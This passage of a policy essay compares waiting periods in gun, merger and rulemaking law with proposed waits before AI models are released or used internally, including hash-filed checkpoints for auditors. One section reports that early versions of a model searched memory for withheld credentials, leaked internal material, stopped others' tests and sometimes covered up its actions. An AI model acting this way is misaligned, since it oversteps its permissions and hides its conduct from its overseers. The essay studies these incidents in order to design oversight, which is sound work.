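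Later work has concentrated on suicide and mostly finds a reduction, but the size varies. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) uses county records from 1959 to 2019 and estimates that waits cut firearm suicides by 12%. Some of its other results are hard to believe. It reports that waits cut firearm suicides among white people by 14.4 per 100,000, or 37%, which implies a starting rate of about 39, but its figures for the whole population imply a starting rate of under 8. Since white people are most of the population, these cannot both be ordinary population rates. The paper also reports that when states repealed their waits, firearm suicides rose 4.5% but suicides by other methods rose 12.6%. Repealing a gun law should not have its largest effect on suicides without guns, so something else was probably changing in those states.

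The studies also define waits differently. Luca and colleagues included states where buyers need a permit that takes time to get. Hadah and colleagues counted only explicit waiting periods, and warn that some of their comparison states therefore have waits in practice.

Arnold and Priestley (2025) found a smaller effect, about 5% fewer gun suicides. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* reports that the effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a wait. Nearer the border, a buyer could drive to a shop in the next state, and only a wait covering a whole region prevents this. RAND (2026), a research organization, completed a ten-year review of gun policy that drew on 207 studies. We Are The Mighty's summary of the review, *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026), reports that only a small number of gun laws consistently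 show measurable effects, and waiting periods are among the policies it singles out.

A buyer could skip the Brady wait for a gun if the local chief of police stated in writing that someone in the household faced a threat to life. The buyer therefore had to persuade an official who gained nothing by agreeing.

The wait's legal purpose was to give police time for a background check. In November 1998 a national computer system made most checks nearly instant, so many states dropped their waits. If a few days' delay also prevented impulsive killings, as Luca and colleagues believe, those states gave up that benefit too. An AI waiting period justified only by the time that safety tests take could be dropped for the same reason once the tests got faster.

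### The wait before a large merger

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size, now well over $100 million, must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait 30 days. For some deals, including cash tender offers, the wait is 15 days. If the agencies want more information, they can issue a "second request", which normally extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have supplied it.

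This is still a waiting period and not a conditional gate, which would block the merger until somebody approved it. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may merge when the wait ends. To stop them, the government has to go to court. The wait therefore puts pressure on the government as well as the companies, since an understaffed agency can't hold up a deal just by failing to review it.

Companies can ask the agencies to end the wait early. If the agencies agree, they must publish a notice, but they need not explain why the deal was harmless. For years they granted most requests. In February 2021 they suspended early termination, supposedly for a short time, and did not resume it until 2025, so even plainly harmless deals had to wait the full period. Congress had created early termination, but the agencies could suspend it without a new law.

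Companies that take control of a business before the wait ends commit an offense known as gun-jumping and can be fined for each day it lasts. In January 2025, three oil companies, XCL Resources, Verdun Oil and EP Energy, were fined a record $5.6 million over a $1.4 billion takeover of EP in 2021. According to the FTC, XCL and Verdun ran parts of EP's business for about three months, starting as soon as they signed the deal, and XCL halted EP's plans for new wells.

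The fine was 0.4% of the price of the deal. The legal maximum in 2025 was about $53,000 a day, so a company that ignored the whole 30-day wait would risk about $1.6 million. The fine alone won't deter a firm that expects to gain more than that by moving a month early. Most companies probably wait because they will need the agencies' goodwill again and because a court can undo the merger. Fines and the threat of a lawsuit don't make the wait physically harder to break, so they deter only people who expect to be caught and care about the consequences.

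### Waits that governments impose on themselves

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires US federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and then publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. The 30 days give people time to prepare. An agency may skip the wait if it finds "good cause" and publishes its reasons with the rule. A similar exception lets it skip the notice and comments if they would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest.

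The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted how often agencies skipped the notice. Between 2003 and 2010 they did so for about 35% of major rules, broadly those with an economic effect of $100 million a year or more, and for about 44% of the rest. In GAO's sample, agencies cited good cause for 77% of the major rules issued without notice and 61% of the others. Multiplying the shares gives

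0.35 × 0.77 = 0.27 and 0.44 × 0.61 = 0.27,

so agencies used the exception for roughly a quarter of all rules, large or small. These counts cover skipped notice, which is not quite the same as a skipped 30-day wait, but the same agencies make both decisions on similar grounds.

A quarter is a high rate for an emergency exception, but that doesn't mean a quarter of rules involved an abuse. GAO found that agencies often cited good cause when Congress had dictated what a rule must contain or set a deadline too short for the normal procedure. Other cases were trivial corrections that nobody would have wanted to comment on. But a government can also use the exception to move faster. In April 2025, President Trump directed agencies to use it to repeal regulations they judged unlawful without first asking for comments.

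The House of Representatives also has a waiting rule, which gives members 72 hours to read most bills before the House takes them up. The majority can waive this without giving a reason by passing a "special rule", a resolution that sets the terms of debate for one bill. The House normally has to wait a day before voting on a special rule, but an earlier special rule can remove that wait too. On December 21, 2020, the House passed a 5,593-page spending and pandemic relief bill within hours of the text's release.

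Waivers of this sort are routine, but counting them would not show how often members were rushed. Special rules commonly waive all procedural objections as a precaution, including objections to violations that have not occurred. A better measure would be the time between the release of each bill's text and the vote.

### Do outside enforcers make waits last?

A wait will probably survive better when an outsider enforces it than when insiders can end it with a vote or a declaration. The table compares the five rules, with the two government procedures listed separately.

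| Wait | Who can lawfully end it early? | Must they give a reason? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario pharmacy safe, 5 minutes | Nobody | No reason is accepted | The regulator, by inspection |
| Brady Act handgun wait, 5 days | The local chief of police, for a threat to life | Yes, in writing | The chief of police, before the sale |
| Merger, usually 30 days | The FTC and the Justice Department | No, only a public notice | The agencies, before the merger |
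| Federal rule, 30 days | The agency that wrote the rule | Yes, published with the rule | A court, if somebody sues |
| House bill, 72 hours | A majority of the House | No | In practice, only voters |

The two waits at the bottom, which insiders can waive, do seem the easiest to set aside. But the merger wait, which has an outside enforcer, also ended early in a large share of cases before 2021. The agencies had already looked at those mergers, and most posed no threat to competition. A wait has served its purpose if an outsider lifts it after checking, so the number of waivers alone is a poor guide to whether a rule is weak.

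An outside enforcer also doesn't guarantee that a wait will last. States repealed many handgun waits after 1998, and the pharmacy rule, which has no exceptions, still depends on staff who can prop the safe open. Ontario's regulator gives examples of violations but no rate, so its record can't be compared with GAO's figures. The five waits also differ in length, purpose and how much people gain by breaking them, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the enforcer.

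These cases suggest a narrower version of the hypothesis, that what matters is whether the person who grants the exception benefits from it. A police chief had no stake in whether a buyer got a handgun on Tuesday or Friday. An agency that finds good cause is excusing itself from a procedure that slows its work, and the House majority is speeding up its own bill. A company that can amend its own AI safety policy is in much the same position as the House.

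### When the reviewer arrives too late

Requiring a reason helps only if somebody can reject it. American courts say they read the good-cause exception narrowly, and they sometimes strike down a rule that relied on it. The truck-engine maker Navistar had chosen a technology that did not meet a federal pollution limit, and it had been using emission credits to make up the difference. In late 2011 it told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the credits would soon run out. In January 2012 the EPA cited good cause and issued a rule, without notice or comment, that let Navistar keep selling the engines if it paid a penalty on each one.

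Navistar's competitors, who had paid to meet the limit, sued. In June 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the rule, reasoning that the only emergency was a threat to Navistar's profits that the company had created itself. The rule was in force for more than four months, even though the EPA's stated reason was public, the court was independent, and the competitors had the money and motive to sue.

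For the earlier test of when forcing a wait is worthwhile, the response time was over four months, and the agency would normally have waited 30 days before the rule took effect. A court that cancels a rule can't give people back the time they should have had before it applied to them. That may be tolerable for engine sales, which stop when the permission ends. Cancellation would be useless if an AI company invoked an emergency exception, such as the one in the AI waiting-period proposal discussed below, to publish a model's weights, since nobody could recall the copies.

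Review therefore has to come before an act that cannot be undone. Under the Brady exception, for example, the buyer needed the police chief's statement before the shop could hand over the gun. In a real emergency, though, the reviewer may be slow or unavailable. A regulator could reduce that risk by having someone on call at all hours and by limiting an approval to the particular emergency. For the flaw in hospital software, it might let the company use its model for the repair while the wait continued for everything else.

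## What waits now stand between a finished AI model and the public?

As of December 2026, no federal rule makes an American AI company wait a fixed number of days between finishing a model and releasing it. Instead, conditional gates and staged access delay frontier models. A conditional gate holds a release back until the model passes a test or somebody approves it. Under staged access, a developer opens a model to a few chosen users before everyone else. An early precedent for staged access is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four steps of increasing size during 2019 because it feared misuse. Under either arrangement, somebody can decide on any day to end the delay, which a time lock prevents.

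### The 30 days in the executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It covers only models that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well they can attack computer systems. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners", selected organizations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order sets no interval between the partners' early access and public release. It is therefore narrower than the 30-day government review before release that news reports have described.

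The words "up to" make 30 days the maximum, so a developer could give the government two days, then send the model to its partners, and still comply with the order. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that participation is voluntary and that developers need not hold a model back until federal evaluators finish. Under another clause, the section does not authorize officials to require licensing or approval.

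The length was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Neither side seems to have justified its number by how long the tests take.

The merger rule described earlier also uses 30 days, but it requires the companies to wait and lets them go ahead if the agencies do nothing. The executive order does not require a developer to wait, nor does it give the developer a right to release the model when the 30 days are over. The order's closing provisions give nobody an enforceable right against the government and leave the agencies' other legal powers intact. Ten days later, the government used one of those powers against Anthropic.

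### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on August 1. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met that week with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss the framework. The administration finalized it in August but still had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News.

A fair argument for keeping the test itself secret is that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. That argument does not apply to the timetable. If outsiders do not know how long a company agreed to wait, they cannot tell whether it did, and they will find it hard to see when officials go beyond the agreement.

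In *Locked Down*, an essay on the government's growing control of AI, Leicht expects officials to delay models that worry them. Once the NSA sees every leading model first, he argues, they won't need a formal power to block a release. They can run the tests slowly, or return a call on Monday instead of Friday. If he is right, a voluntary window of up to 30 days could become, in practice, a required wait with no time limit.

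### GPT-5.6 and approval by customer

The government influenced one release before the framework existed. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the administration wanted the company to give its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, calls this the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy.

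This was staged access with a separate approval for each customer. It had no set end date, so OpenAI could not wait for it to expire. It was formally only a request, but OpenAI had recently seen what could happen to a company that released a model without the government's agreement.

### Mythos and Fable

That example was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had first delayed this class of model voluntarily. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months. In April, Anthropic gave a preview to about 150 organizations through Project Glasswing. They used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems and reported more than 10,000 critical ones, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*.

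Finding a flaw does not repair it, so the count does not measure how much safer those organizations became. But the head start probably helped them a good deal. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already public Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An organization that takes a week to install a repair would be exposed for most of that week if attackers had the same model.

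On June 9, Anthropic released one version of the model, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The other version, Mythos 5, lacked the strictest of those safeguards and remained restricted to vetted partners. Anthropic planned to give more vetted users access to Mythos 5 but had no clear timeline. The company itself judged that the safeguards were good enough, and it had a financial interest in that judgment. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier. But a company interested only in revenue probably would not have waited four months.

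The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts that three days after the launch, Anthropic announced that the government had restricted access to Fable 5. The government used export controls, which according to Leicht took the model off the market altogether. The government relented after long negotiations in which Anthropic demonstrated its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests so the model can refuse them. Leicht also reports that the government stopped Anthropic from expanding access under Project Glasswing.

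So the administration disclaimed any power of approval in its June 2 order, then stopped a product by other means. Leicht thinks no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking first. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) likewise describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. American developers therefore face a conditional gate in practice, though no statute sets out what a model must do to pass it or how soon officials must answer.

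### Anthropic's pause

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the pause will last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". The pause has no end date, so it is a conditional gate.

Johnson's article treats this pause and a separate six-week delay as one. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) makes clear that the six-week delay applies to the training of Anthropic's next model. That delay is closer to a waiting period than the pause is, because it has a minimum length. Amodei said Anthropic might extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. But Anthropic set the six weeks itself and could also cut them short.

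The release pause is public, which gives it some force. Anthropic had first sold shares on the stock market only 11 days before, and reporters and investors would notice a new model at once. They would find it harder to tell whether the classifiers had improved enough to justify the release, because the standard is whatever Anthropic believes more capable models require. Outside evaluators might be able to check. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models close to that of employees. METR tests what AI models can do unaided, and SecureBio works on biological threats. This access would help them detect a premature release, but it does not give them the power to stop one.

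In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced these steps, Amodei (2026) also proposed principles for legislation, including a wait before a company uses a new model to improve its successors. The arrangements for public release mostly don't cover such internal use.

### How long do outside testers get?

A gate that depends on testing needs to allow enough time for good tests. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Twenty business days are 28 calendar days, so the American order's maximum is only slightly longer than the EU's recommended minimum.

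The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines. The Code's 20 days are time allowed for testers. Release doesn't automatically follow when they end, and testing for longer doesn't give a company the right to release its model.

Most documented testing periods are much shorter than this. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the periods that companies and testers have disclosed, including these.

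| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

GPT-5 comes closest to the EU figure. METR received a first version on July 10, 2025, and OpenAI released the model on August 7, 20 business days later. For Claude Opus 4.6, the British institute had 15% of the recommended time. Apollo Research, another outside tester, received a version of that model 12 days before release. It declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

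An AI model compiled most of the list, with human spot checks, and the list omits every model whose developer did not disclose the period. The companies also run their own tests, which may last longer. Even so, companies or testers chose to make these periods public, and the undisclosed ones are unlikely to all be much longer.

It is also hard to decide when a waiting period should start. Testers often receive an early checkpoint, as METR did with GPT-4.5, and the developer keeps training the model while they work. A company could give testers a checkpoint on the first of the month, change the model substantially on the 25th and release it on the 29th. The testers would have had their 20 business days, but with a different model than the one released. A strict rule would restart the waiting period after any substantial change, and someone other than the developer would have to decide what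 counts as substantial.

Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline is for hiring and does not guarantee the auditors any minimum time with a model.

### Three bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would put the government's power over releases into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Congress has passed none of them.

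Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organizations would do the testing. This is a purely conditional gate. Under a licensing system, a model normally stays unreleased if the regulator fails to act, so the developer would bear any delay caused by an understaffed office.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, summarizes the July version, which she has since revised. Developers would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks "before or when" they deploy it, so a company could release both at the same time. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, explains that larger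 developers, those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a published safety framework and an independent audit every year. A company could release a model the week after one audit and not face another for nearly twelve months.

The July version allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation would cost at most $30 million, less than 0.04% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it first sold shares to the public. As with mergers completed early, the fine alone would be a weak deterrent, and the government's power to block a model would matter more.

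The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before either internal or public use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI, the federal center for AI testing and standards, could limit how fast a company's models grew in capability, which might let it require a minimum interval between models.

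It is unclear whether any of the bills sets a fixed waiting period before release. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions no minimum number of days, but it covers all three bills in a few paragraphs and could easily have left one out. The one long fixed period it describes would delay the regulator, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Even so, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

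In July, Schiff and members of both parties introduced a separate bill that would make voluntary delays easier but not require them. Competitors who agree to hold back products risk violating antitrust law. According to Sen. Schiff's office (2026), the bill would let AI companies coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models if they give written notice first and act only to reduce security risks.

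The case for gates over clocks is that a gate responds to what testers find, while a clock can run out before a serious problem is solved. But a gate requires someone to judge how much risk is acceptable. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) agrees that the government should have this power but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because the science of measuring these risks is too immature. A fixed wait avoids that problem because checking whether the time has passed requires no judgment about risk.

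Tests and waiting periods can also work together, like the pair of locks on Sargent's vault door. A release rule could require a model to pass its tests and wait at least 30 days. Officials in a hurry could still approve a model too easily, but they couldn't do it before the 30 days were up.

### Who controls each delay?

The table sets out who controls each arrangement, with the three bills as proposals.

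| Arrangement | Type | Who starts it? | Who can shorten or end it? | What happens if a company ignores it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, up to 30 days | Voluntary access before staged release | The developer, by giving access | The developer | Nothing under the order itself |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Staged access, with a gate for each customer | The government, by request | The government | No stated penalty, but officials may use other powers |
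| Mythos restriction | Staged access | Anthropic | Anthropic, though officials stopped one expansion | Nothing, since Anthropic set the rule |
| Fable 5 restriction | Conditional gate, after release | The government | The government | Penalties under export law |
| Anthropic's release pause | Conditional gate | Anthropic | Anthropic | Damage to its reputation |
| EU Code, 20 business days | Guideline for testing time | The developer, by giving testers a model | The developer, if it can justify less time | The Commission may question whether it complies with the AI Act |
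| MONITOR Act | Conditional gate | The developer, by seeking approval | The regulator | The release is unlawful |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Reporting and audits, with emergency powers | The developer, by deploying a model | No fixed wait before release | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| SAFE AI Act | Conditional gate | Government evaluators, by testing | The regulator | The Commerce Secretary can block the model |

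Of the arrangements already in use, the Fable restriction was the only one that was legally binding and that the company could not end. But it began three days too late to prevent the release.

### Why the wait matters most for open-weight models

A discovery that came three days late was tolerable for Fable because Anthropic could still cut off access. For an open-weight model, a delay before release is anyone's last chance to act on a discovery.

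An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that does one unit of harm each day outsiders can use it. The harm stops a year after the developer finishes the model, because by then defenders can protect against the flaw. The developer can withdraw a hosted model, which customers use on the developer's computers, one day after discovering the flaw, but it cannot withdraw an open-weight model. The table shows how much harm a 30-day wait prevents, counting days from when the developer finishes the model.

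| Developer discovers the flaw on | Harm prevented, hosted model | Harm prevented, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 21 units | 365 units |
| Day 40 | 30 units | 30 units |

In the first row, the developer learns of the flaw during the wait and never releases the model. Without the wait, the hosted model would have been available for 21 days and the open-weight model for the whole year. In the second row, the wait ends before anyone finds the flaw, so it only postpones the release of either model by 30 days. The extra benefit for open weights comes entirely from problems found before release. A company that strictly observes the 30-day wait but leaves its open-weight model untouched gains little from the delay.

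A developer could find more problems in time by offering the model as a hosted service first and publishing the weights later. Many people would then use the model while the developer could still withdraw it. But this trial would miss some dangers, because safeguards that work on a hosted model may fail once the weights are public. Leicht points out that people can train such safeguards out of an open-weight model, so the classifiers that satisfied the government about Fable would not solve the problem. During the wait, testers would have to try removing the safeguards and then measure what the model could do.

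The American arrangements also cover few of the models for which a wait would matter most. Leicht notes that the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Their developers have little reason to join a voluntary American framework. Once they have published the weights, a US restriction can make the models harder to use in the United States but cannot withdraw them elsewhere.

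## How would a wait before a new model helps build its successor work?

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. It comes in degrees. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used models to filter training data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. In the extreme case, which he calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor without any human taking part or understanding how it did so. Models can't do this yet, but he thinks they may be able to soon, and that no company should let them.

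The middle case is a loop that still includes people. Employees have the current model write code and run experiments, which produces a better model that they use for the next round. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported in June that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believed the loop was already the main reason AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

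METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas and Anthropic probably gave them more. If Tadepalli is right, a wait that keeps new models out of research would not affect a large part of the acceleration.

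### Why put the clock on internal use?

Delaying only the public release does not slow this loop. Anthropic's employees began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the public first got a model of that class 15 weeks later, on June 9. *Beware delaying public deployment* cites this delay to argue that developers should not hold a model back from the public unless they also delay development and internal use.

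Internal use also has dangers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists misuse by insiders, harmful actions by the model and theft of the weights. A wait before internal use postpones the first two dangers but not theft, because the weights are stored on the company's computers throughout.

The purpose of a wait determines what it should block. To slow the loop in which each model helps build the next, a company only has to keep the new model out of AI research. To give testers time before a model can do damage, the company has to keep it out of ordinary work too, because it could do damage there as well, for example by deleting files in the accounts department.

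### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos

Anthropic had already tried a 24-hour review before general internal use of a model, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with that model. Previously, employees could start using a new version as soon as tests during training showed it was ready. This time, the company let only a small group test the first usable version and kept it out of its agentic tools, in which a model carries out long tasks on its own.

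The testers ran about a dozen sets of checks at once. For example, they replayed a week of employees' real coding requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no sign that it was consistently pursuing harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block. The review was therefore a conditional gate, run entirely by insiders, with a day set aside for the tests.

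It missed the worst behavior. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In some, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that Anthropic had withheld. Once it posted internal material on a public website, and once it shut down other researchers' tests along with the one it had been told to stop. Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let employees use them.

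A longer review would have helped with rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its sessions, the chance of seeing at least one case in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Anthropic found clear cover-ups by early versions in fewer than one in a million sessions with its coding tool. At a rate of one in a million, testers would need about 3 million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing a cover-up. They would have to run all 3 million in a 24-hour review, about 214,000 a day over two weeks, or about 33,000 a day over 90 days.

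More time would not have solved everything, because Anthropic's automated tests did not imitate very long work sessions well, and a small group of testers could not match the variety of tasks that a whole company gives a model. The worst incidents came to light because employees were using the model while Anthropic monitored it. A strict ban on internal use might only have postponed them, unless the testers had spent the time building realistic copies of the company's systems.

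### Amodei's 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's 14

In November, Amodei proposed that legislation set a waiting period for any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". During the wait, nobody could use the model to improve future frontier models. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. He mentions no power to shorten it. If the agency lacked that power, insiders could not get early release by lobbying it, although Congress could still change the law. Legislators would have to decide how much more capable a model must be before the wait applies.

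Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote his description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Operators slide control rods into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction, which they can do without stopping it. The wait would similarly slow AI research without stopping it, because researchers would continue with the best model already cleared for use. That model may be only slightly worse than the new one, so estimates of the time gained are in months rather than years.

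Anthropic's own commitment is much shorter. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". It is adopting the wait "as an experiment". The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

Under this wording, employees could use the new model from the first day for many purposes, such as answering customers, repairing security flaws or studying how to make models safer, but not to design a better training method. A cheaper model that is no more capable than existing ones would not have to wait. Because the limit depends on the purpose of the work, the same coding task could be allowed in one project and forbidden in another.

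Unlike a complete ban, this narrow wait lets employees discover a model's faults in everyday work, much as they did with Mythos, before the model helps build its successor. But those faults appear on the company's real systems.

The 14-day commitment is meant to stop a new model from starting work on the next one immediately, and Amodei thinks even a short delay does that. Fourteen days is half the minimum testing time that the EU's Code of Practice recommends, but the commitment does not require any testing.

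The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he objects that Amodei will not adopt his own recommended wait unless competitors do the same. He argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

Amodei's main defense is competition. He notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. This explains why he wants a law, but not why Anthropic chose 14 days instead of, say, 30. The experiment may still be useful practice, as Lifland suggests, because Anthropic will have to work out which tasks count as research and how to keep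 the model away from them.

### Filing a checkpoint with an auditor

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes a more detailed design, which would work as follows.

1. A legislature sets the length of the wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. More capable models may need longer because some of their problems take more time to find, such as those that appear when many copies work together or when a model remembers earlier tasks.

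2. The developer checks whether the rule covers its new family of models. It does as soon as any checkpoint in the family is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, provided that it is also above a fixed minimum. A developer that wrongly treats a family as exempt would pay a penalty, which annawang leaves open.

3. The developer saves a checkpoint and sends its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, to an auditor. This starts the clock for that checkpoint.

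4. Until the clock runs out, the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. It may also keep training the same weights, which does not count as using them.

5. When the wait ends, employees may use that checkpoint for other work. Each later checkpoint has a clock of its own.

6. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early, but only for dealing with a specific incident. A public body then confirms or revokes the decision within a set time.

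annawang considered stopping further training during the wait as well, but rejected the idea for two reasons. Developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing if each one held up their work. Better training methods would also accumulate while they waited, so progress could jump once training resumed.

This arrangement is closer to a time-delay lock than to a time lock, because the developer can start the countdown on any day. The basic rule sets a minimum wait but doesn't require the model to pass any tests, so if testers found a serious fault on the ninth day of a 10-day wait, the wait would still end the next day. Someone would need a separate power to hold the model back after that, such as the power to block internal deployment, which Amodei also wants the government to have.

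The emergency exception is narrower than most in American government procedure. annawang's example is a model that is already causing damage when its developer has just trained a corrected version that could counter it. But the public body's review comes only after the work has begun, which is too late if the auditor has approved an irreversible act.

### What does a hash prove?

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. One common function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the weights. A developer can therefore file the hash without showing the auditor the model.

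Suppose a developer files a hash of a model's weights on March 1 and lets the auditor examine the weights on March 31. If the auditor hashes the weights again and the two hashes match, those exact weights existed by March 1. A developer cannot file a made-up hash in March and train a model to fit it later, because there are about 10^77 possible hashes and no known shortcut for finding weights that produce a chosen one.

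The weights may be older than the filing, but filing late doesn't help the developer under this rule, because the wait starts only at filing. The main weakness is that a hash can't show whether anyone ran the model, since running a model doesn't change its weights. The auditor also can't use the hash to detect checkpoints that the developer never filed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends that developers commit every checkpoint to an independent body in this way, but someone would still have to check that none were missing.

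Requiring an exact match also causes a practical problem. Before putting a model to use, engineers often compress it by storing each weight less precisely. The compressed model behaves almost identically but has a different hash, so the wait would restart under a literal reading of the rule. annawang mentions that the clock could instead start from a checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the one the company eventually uses. Nearly identical files have hashes that look unrelated, so the auditor would have to judge similarity by comparing the weights or the models' behavior.

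### One model, with dates

Suppose the law sets a 30-day wait and a company is training a new model in the spring of 2027. The dates and events are invented.

| Date | What happens | First day for ordinary internal use |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Checkpoint A turns out to be substantially more capable than the company's current model, and the company files its hash | March 31 |
| March 15 | The company files checkpoint B | April 14 |
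| April 1 | Planned training ends, and the company files checkpoint C | May 1 |
| April 9 | Testers find that C sometimes reports results of tests it never ran | No change |
| April 12 | The company finishes retraining C and files the result as checkpoint D | May 12 |

Until March 31, employees work with the old model. They can then use A, even though the company is still training later versions. They can use B two weeks after that. Because the waits overlap, the company can keep working with models at least 30 days behind its newest one instead of stopping for 30 days after each checkpoint.

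Repairing the fault delays the company by 11 days, because D becomes available on May 12 and C would have been available on May 1. A company in a race might prefer to use C as it is, and the wait alone would not prevent that. But the rule does give companies a reason to test early. If testers had found the same fault in A in early March, the company could have repaired it before filing C.

Suppose that on April 20 criminals attack several hospitals with a stolen model, and D can help stop them. The auditor could release D that day to the security team responding to the attack. The company's researchers would still have to wait until May 12 to use D to help build the next model.

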